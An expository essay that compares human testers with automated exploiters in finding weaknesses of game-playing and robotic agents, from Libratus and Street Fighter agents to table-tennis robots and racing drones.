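In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. Les and Kim had been on the team that studied Claudico. The four had reason to share what they found, because a bet size that worked against the program in one player's games might work in everyone's. But the prize money gave them a reason not to share. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 was divided according to how far each finished ahead of the weakest of the four, so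 sharing a discovery could reduce a player's own winnings.

The program used the players' searches as a guide to its own gaps. At the end of each day, it:

1. counted which bet sizes the four players had used most in the first betting round;
2. chose several that were both common and far from any size it had stored;
3. computed responses to them overnight;
4. added the responses that were ready by morning to its stored strategy.

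Libratus chose which gaps to repair without considering whether a bet had won money. It could therefore close a gap before anyone knew whether it mattered, so the list of repairs isn't a list of proven exploits. Libratus also kept changing, so a plan that worked one day might fail the next.

Libratus won by 147 mbb/g and beat all four players individually. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Brown recalled people saying they hadn't believed anyone could beat top players by such a margin, especially playing the way Libratus did. Its style surprised the players partly because it made oversized bets, while most professionals bet between half the pot and the full pot. These bets exposed a gap in human play during a match in which the players were looking for weaknesses in the program.

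### Can professionals measure exploitability?

Critics of human testing can point to noise, fatigue and the small number of experts. Each of Libratus's opponents played about 1,500 hands a day. DeepStack's opponents typically thought for 22 seconds per hand. At that pace, 1,500 hands played one at a time would take more than nine hours.

Noise is the bigger problem. Results in this game vary by about 13 big blinds a hand, so without correcting for luck, one player's daily average has a margin of error of about 660 mbb/g. A player who tried a new bet size all day couldn't tell from the score whether it had gained or lost 300 mbb/g. Pooling all four players' hands cuts the margin to about 330 mbb/g, which is still far too wide. Libratus might also have repaired the gap in its strategy by the next morning. The players had to judge new tactics mostly by reasoning about individual hands.

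Local best response doesn't get tired and can play 100,000 hands against a bot, but it can also miss large weaknesses. Against a bot that always calls, the best strategy is to wait for all the cards and go all-in with a better than even chance. A player does this in half of all hands and wins three quarters of them, which with 200 big blinds at stake gives

$$200 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 50$$

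big blinds a hand. Local best response won only 34, because it went all-in as soon as it was ahead. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round, it won 49. The large wins in the earlier table also depended on this instruction, so they owe something to human judgement about where to look.

Local best response did worse against the bot that kept every card distinct. When both sides could use only the bot's own bet sizes, local best response lost 536 mbb/g, although an exact best response would have won 90. Its losses to DeepStack are in the same range, so they don't rule out a weakness that a longer plan could exploit. A person might find such a plan because people can give up a little now to win more later, while local best response looks only one action ahead.

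### Recent exploiters and language models

Local best response needs the opponent's exact probabilities, which human poker players never have. AlphaExploitem, the 2026 program that adapts to its opponents, uses the record of earlier hands. When Murgoci and colleagues hid that record, the program's winnings from flawed opponents fell by about half. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game with three cards, the full program won about 0.38 big blinds a hand from the flawed opponents it had trained against, while a version of an earlier program won about 0.03.

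How much the agent appeared to improve against unfamiliar opponents in Kuhn poker depended on the unit of measurement. Its winnings in big blinds hardly changed during training, but they rose steadily as a share of what a best response would have won from each opponent. Some opponents had only small flaws, so improvements against them were hidden in the big-blind average, which was dominated by opponents with larger flaws.

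Language models can also play poker if a program describes each situation to them in words. Murgoci and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Provost and colleagues as evidence that these models struggle to match specialised poker programs, especially against opponents that play close to equilibrium. Matches between language models, such as those in Game Arena, rank the models but don't measure how much a best response would win against each one.

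Running local best response on a language model would require many model calls, because the method depends on what the opponent would do with each of up to 1,326 private hands after every bet it considers. A specialised program can often compute all of those responses at once, but an evaluator would normally have to query a language model separately for each hand. With four bet sizes, that could mean about 5,300 times as many calls as ordinary play, and ten times that if the evaluator had to estimate each probability from ten answers. Kuhn poker is small enough that an evaluator could ask the model to make every possible decision many times, then calculate a best response to its estimated policy.

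## What human testers and automated exploiters each miss

Local best response won thousands of milli-big-blinds a hand from competition poker bots, while professionals won about 92 from Claudico. Because those were different programs, we can't infer from the gap which method searches better. People and an exploiter would have to attack the same agent. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried both on agents trained for Street Fighter II, a video game in which two characters fight until one runs out of health.

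### Two attacks on the same Street Fighter agents

FightLadder is software that connects learning programs to five old fighting games. In the main tests, both sides played the same character, Ryu. The programs saw a small image of the screen. They could perform a special move, such as a fireball, with a single action, while a person has to enter it as a sequence of buttons.

Li and colleagues first trained one agent against the game's hardest built-in opponent, then trained it further by five methods in which two sides learn from playing each other. Under independent learning, each side faces only the other's current version. Two-timescale learning is the same, except that one side learns more slowly. The other three methods keep old versions as opponents. Fictitious self-play samples them evenly, PSRO (policy-space response oracles) weights them by solving for an equilibrium among them,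 and league training copies AlphaStar's league.

To measure exploitability, the researchers froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. The table gives results for agents playing on the left and right of the screen. The exploiters' win rates are averages over three training runs.

| Training method | Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
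|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The league agent with the highest rating was 600 points above the independent agent and had trained for 14 times as many steps. Under the Elo formula, it would be expected to take 97% of the points in a match between them. But an exploiter beat it in 94% of games, compared with 96% against the independent agent. With only three runs each, that difference could easily be noise.

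Li and colleagues call the exploiter's win rate "exploitability", so a perfect agent would score about 0.5 on their scale. If a win instead counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 94% win rate against the league agent means its exploitability is at least 0.88.

None of these agents was superhuman. On the right-hand side, the built-in opponent was rated 1541, higher than any trained agent. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how little a rating reveals than of how the strongest agents fail.

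An exploiter's win rate also depends on how well the exploiter learns, and Li and colleagues say this is why they added an interface that lets people play against any of the trained agents. People played at the same control frequency as the agents, according to the project's website, so neither side could win by pressing buttons faster. The default is one action every eight frames, or about 7.5 a second if the game runs at 60 frames a second.

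The agents held up against direct attacks, which they often blocked. The people did better when they blocked the agent's attacks and waited for the right moment to land a low kick. This beat the agents "rather consistently", regardless of how they had been trained. Li and colleagues don't report the number of players, games or human wins, so we can't compare the people's success with the exploiters'.

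The automated exploiters had already shown that every agent could be beaten, but the human players found a strategy simple enough to describe in a sentence.

One plan may have worked against all the agents because they had a common ancestor, the agent trained against the built-in opponent. The reward is another possible cause. During training, damage dealt counted three times as much as damage taken, with a bonus for winning, so an agent that dealt 10 points of damage and took 20 still scored 3 × 10 − 20 = 10 before any bonus. That may have taught the agents to trade blows when they should have waited, which would help an opponent who blocks and then kicks. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

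If the exploiters trained with the same reward, they also had little incentive to wait. Removing that reward could have made their training worse, because Li and colleagues found that their learning methods did badly when the reward depended only on winning or losing. The human testers did not have this problem because they were just trying to win.

### Faults outside the simulator

An exploiter for a video game can train in the game itself, but one for a robot usually has to train in a simulator, and any error in the simulator limits what it can find.

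D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, tested a Google DeepMind robot against 29 people it had never played. A professional coach had sorted the players by skill. The robot couldn't serve, so the human always served, and neither side could score on the serve.

| Opponents | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
|---|---|---|
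| Beginner | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced and above | 0% | 34% |
| All | 45% | 49% |

Each match had three games. The robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player, partly because people were still getting used to it. In later games, the better players noticed that it had trouble with underspin, a backward rotation that makes the ball drop off the opponent's paddle. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments were significantly more likely to have won their match. They were also more skilled, so this alone doesn't prove that underspin caused their wins.

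D'Ambrosio and colleagues checked the players' impression by measuring how often the robot returned each kind of ball. Its return rate dropped to 50% on balls with moderate underspin and soon reached zero as the underspin increased. It still returned 60% of balls with a fairly strong forward spin, about 13 turns a second.

Before the study, the developers had already listed underspin as a weakness, along with very fast balls, very low balls and balls that land close to the net. The players did well to find the underspin problem within three games, but they rediscovered only part of this list. Only a few mentioned speed or reach.

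An automated exploiter might not have found the robot's weakness against underspin. *Robotic Table Tennis* (2023) describes an earlier version of the system, which couldn't measure spin directly and trained in a simulator without it. An exploiter training in that simulator could never have hit an underspin ball. The 2024 simulator did include spin, but the robot's results in simulation still didn't reliably predict how it would play in matches. One of its fast forehand skills landed 73% of balls in simulation and 33% against people. D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute such gaps both to errors in the simulator and to people deliberately playing harder balls.

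People can find these faults only if the rules let them try. *HITTER* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that plays table tennis and assumes the ball has almost no spin. The robot returned 24 of 26 balls in one test, but it can't reach very short balls. Human opponents therefore have to avoid these shots, which a competitive opponent would play first.

Sony's table-tennis robot, Ace, is much stronger. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*. By spring 2026 it had improved enough to beat eight of nine professionals, as Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*.

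Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation, partly by playing against itself. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes an error that the team found only by testing Ace against increasingly strong people. The simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so a smash that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. An exploiter trained in the same simulator would have learned the same wrong landing points, and might even have learned to win with shots that don't work on a real table.

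Matches also tested the machinery. Mukai and colleagues used recorded games against elite players to calculate that one of the arm's motors had come within 6% of its torque limit. A larger motor raised the smallest margin for the same movements to 54%.

Simulation is better for measuring how often something rare happens. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing drones in a league and then raced them against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the drone always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the course on average before crashing or finishing. In four races against three drones, he completed 58% and the drones 92%. He usually trailed and took increasing risks to catch up.

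Five races without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Geles and colleagues therefore also simulated 64,000 races with four drones each, which let them compare training methods and count the types of crash. Most crashes were collisions with opponents, not with gates or walls. Flying that many real races, at about 15 seconds each, would take 11 days without a break, and every bad collision could destroy a drone.

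But the simulated opponents had trained to race well in general, not to beat this particular drone, and Schaepper was trying to win races rather than cause crashes. An exploiter rewarded for forcing a collision, or a pilot willing to sacrifice a drone, might show that the league-trained drones are much less safe than either set of races suggests.

### Ideas, practice and skilled hands

Human testers start with ideas from experience. Anyone who has played fighting games, for example, knows to block and counterattack. This kind of experience helps most with long plans, such as the split push in Dota 2.

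The same experience makes people overlook plans that seem absurd. Few human players would think of stopping a runner by lying on the ground, as Gleave and colleagues' exploiter did. Go players had years to find the cyclic attack on KataGo themselves, but they learned it from an exploiter. An exploiter can find these plans because its search isn't limited by ideas of what good play looks like.

An automated exploiter also gets far more practice than a human tester. In FightLadder's fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training, each new opponent trained for 10 million steps. At eight frames a step, that is about 370 hours of play at normal speed, or six months of playing two hours a day. People need fewer attempts because they can reason about why something worked. The table-tennis players found the underspin problem in three games of roughly 20 points each.

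Human testers can't always exploit a weakness they know about. Some intermediate players noticed gaps in the DeepMind robot's play but couldn't hit the shots needed to exploit them. The level-one kills against OpenAI's one-on-one Dota agent also took unusual skill. An automated exploiter has perfect control in a simulator, so it can find weaknesses that people lack the physical skill to exploit.

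Whether a weakness found by an automated exploiter matters depends on who will play against the agent. If all its opponents are unaided people, a trick that needs a reaction within 30 milliseconds is harmless. A developer can test whether people could exploit the agent by retraining the exploiter with a human-like delay and action rate. If it still wins, people may be able to copy its strategy. If opponents can use their own software, the developer can't dismiss the original exploit.

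Sony AI puts Ace's total delay at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players, so nobody will beat it by reacting faster. Human opponents have to find shots that it predicts or returns badly, and those shots expose errors in the simulator.

### Explaining a win and repeating it

A person who wins can usually explain their plan, which makes it easy to pass on. An automated exploiter produces a network and recorded games, and somebody then has to work out which of its behaviors help it win, since some may have no effect.

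A human explanation can be wrong, however. Claudico's designers took its very large bets for a mistake, although the players later found them profitable.

An explanation of why an exploit works is easier to test with a program than with a human opponent. Gleave and colleagues could test theirs by hiding the exploiter from the runner, because the exploiter behaved the same way whether or not the runner could see it. A person asked to repeat a trick a thousand times would get bored, improve or try something else. Guilherme Maeda, who evaluates Ace's performance, told Sony AI that warm-up, fatigue and confidence can affect a match. He also said that new opponents often reveal flaws nobody had seen, so developers who always invited the same reliable player to reduce this variation could miss some of them.

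Repetition is even harder when the agent adapts. DeepMind's table-tennis robot used fixed skills but changed how often it used each one during a match. Against intermediate players, it did worse in the second game and better in the third. A shot that won points early might have stopped working because the robot had switched skills, even though each skill had the same weaknesses as before.

### What a test costs

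For a game that runs on a computer, an automated exploiter usually costs less than human testers. Li and colleagues trained all their Street Fighter agents on one server with eight graphics processors. Libratus's four human opponents shared $200,000 for playing 120,000 hands, or about $1.67 a hand. Local best response can play that many hands for the cost of some computing time.

A strong but slow agent can remove this advantage. The Diplomacy agent SearchBot was too slow to train an exploiter against, but Moore and Fried could still play it themselves.

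Automated testing is even harder with physical robots. A person needs only a paddle and a safety briefing to play against the DeepMind robot, but an automated exploiter would need a robot of its own. Gleave and colleagues trained their exploiters for 20 million steps, which would take 111 hours of uninterrupted play at 50 commands a second. A simulator avoids the wear on the robots and the long wait, but building a good one takes a lot of expert work.

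The cost of testing also depends on its purpose. A few hours with skilled players may be enough to learn that a robot can't handle underspin, but estimating the chance of a one-in-a-thousand collision with people would be very expensive.

### Who found each weakness

| Agent and weakness | Who found it | Who could repeat it | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's one-on-one Dota agent: early magic wand | Pajkatt | not tested | yes, by training with the item |
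| OpenAI Five: split push and invisibility | teams in public play | one team, ten times in a row | no, OpenAI retired the agent |
| 2017 Melee agent: crouching at the edge | a human player | not reported | apparently, in later agents |
| Arimaa programs: swindles | human players | many players | partly, in Sharp |
| KataGo: cyclic attack | an automated exploiter | the exploiter and human experts | partly; new variants still worked |
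| Competition poker bots: simplified cards and bets | local best response | any program with the bot's probabilities | avoided by DeepStack's design |
| Street Fighter II agents: several weaknesses | exploiters and people | both | no |
| DeepMind's table-tennis robot: underspin | its developers, then players | the more skilled players | not in the 2024 study |
| Ace: very fast shots land too long | its developers, in games with strong players | not reported | still in progress in April 2026 |

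People found several of these weaknesses without help from a program, but no case in the table shows that people find what exploiters miss. Showing that would require a case in which a strong exploiter attacked an agent and failed, and people then beat the same agent repeatedly.

No one has reported training an exploiter against the versions of OpenAI Five, the Melee agent or the Arimaa programs that people beat. An exploiter might have missed the split push because long plans are hard to learn, but nobody tested this. AlphaStar's league included exploiters, but the people who played AlphaStar in anonymous ladder games were not really searching for its weaknesses.

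When human testers and automated exploiters faced the same kind of agent, the exploiters did at least as well. They beat all the Street Fighter agents, and in *VGC-Bench* they won about 100% of games against Pokémon agents that strong players had also learned to beat. The exploiters came closest to failing against DeepStack, which beat local best response heavily. But the professionals also lost to DeepStack, and their best result may have been luck.

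Exploiters can fail, as they did against Timbers and colleagues' later chess agents and two of Gleave and colleagues' sumo wrestlers. In both cases, other programs did better than the exploiter. A strong human player might well have beaten the chess agents too, but Timbers and colleagues didn't test them against people.

The claim is strongest for robots, because an exploiter can't find a fault that its simulator leaves out. Even so, the DeepMind team had identified the underspin problem before the study's participants did.

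There is better evidence that automated exploiters find weaknesses people miss than there is for the reverse. KataGo's weakness became public through an exploiter, and local best response won far more against poker bots than the narrow margins in their competitions had suggested was possible.

The comparison may be unfair to people, though. Once a human player has beaten an agent, its developer will usually fix the problem or move on, and has little reason to use computing time on an exploiter just to see whether it would miss the same weakness. In a fair trial, researchers would freeze an agent, run the best available exploiters against it, keep the results secret and then let people play the same version. The published Melee agents would be good candidates, since anyone can run them as often as they like.

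### Combining the two

People and exploiters can make each other's searches easier. A curriculum that starts the exploiter near the end of a winning plan and works backwards is much faster than random play, but it needs the positions along the way, which a recording of a single human win supplies.

A person's single recorded win against the agent could be a fluke. Starting the exploiter from several points in the recording, and varying the agent's replies, would show whether the person's plan works reliably. The exploiter can also help test plans that people can describe but not carry out, such as a table-tennis shot that an intermediate player has thought of but can't hit.

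A large collection of human games can give an exploiter many sensible plans to improve on, as it did for AlphaStar's exploiters. Human judgement can also narrow an exploiter's search, as it did for local best response.

Automated exploiters can also help human testers, as happened with KataGo. Li and colleagues have published videos of their exploiters, which a Street Fighter player could watch for tricks beyond blocking and low kicks. It makes sense to show such games to only some of the testers, because those who have seen them will probably refine the same idea, while the others are more likely to come up with something new.

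D'Ambrosio and colleagues built a related loop into the training of their table-tennis robot:

1. They recorded 40 minutes of play between people, plus 480 balls from a throwing machine.
2. From each shot, they worked out the ball's starting position, speed and spin, and trained the robot in simulation to return those balls.
3. They let people play the robot and recorded every ball, marking the ones it missed or failed to return.
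4. They added these balls to the collection, gave more weight to the types that the robot handled badly, and trained it again.

Over three months, more than 50 people took part in seven rounds of ordinary play and two of serves. The collection of rally balls grew from about 2,600 to 14,200, and the robot was still improving at the end. People were finding difficult shots, and the simulator let the robot practise each one far more often than a person could have hit it. This differs from an automated exploiter because no program was searching for the robot's worst shots.

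The loop could cover only the shots that those people chose to play. Of the 1,174 very fast balls in the final collection, 838 came from the initial recordings and the first round, and the next six rounds added 336. D'Ambrosio and colleagues tried to train a skill for fast balls but couldn't, partly because they had too few examples. Very fast balls were still on their list of known weaknesses when the 29 matches began.
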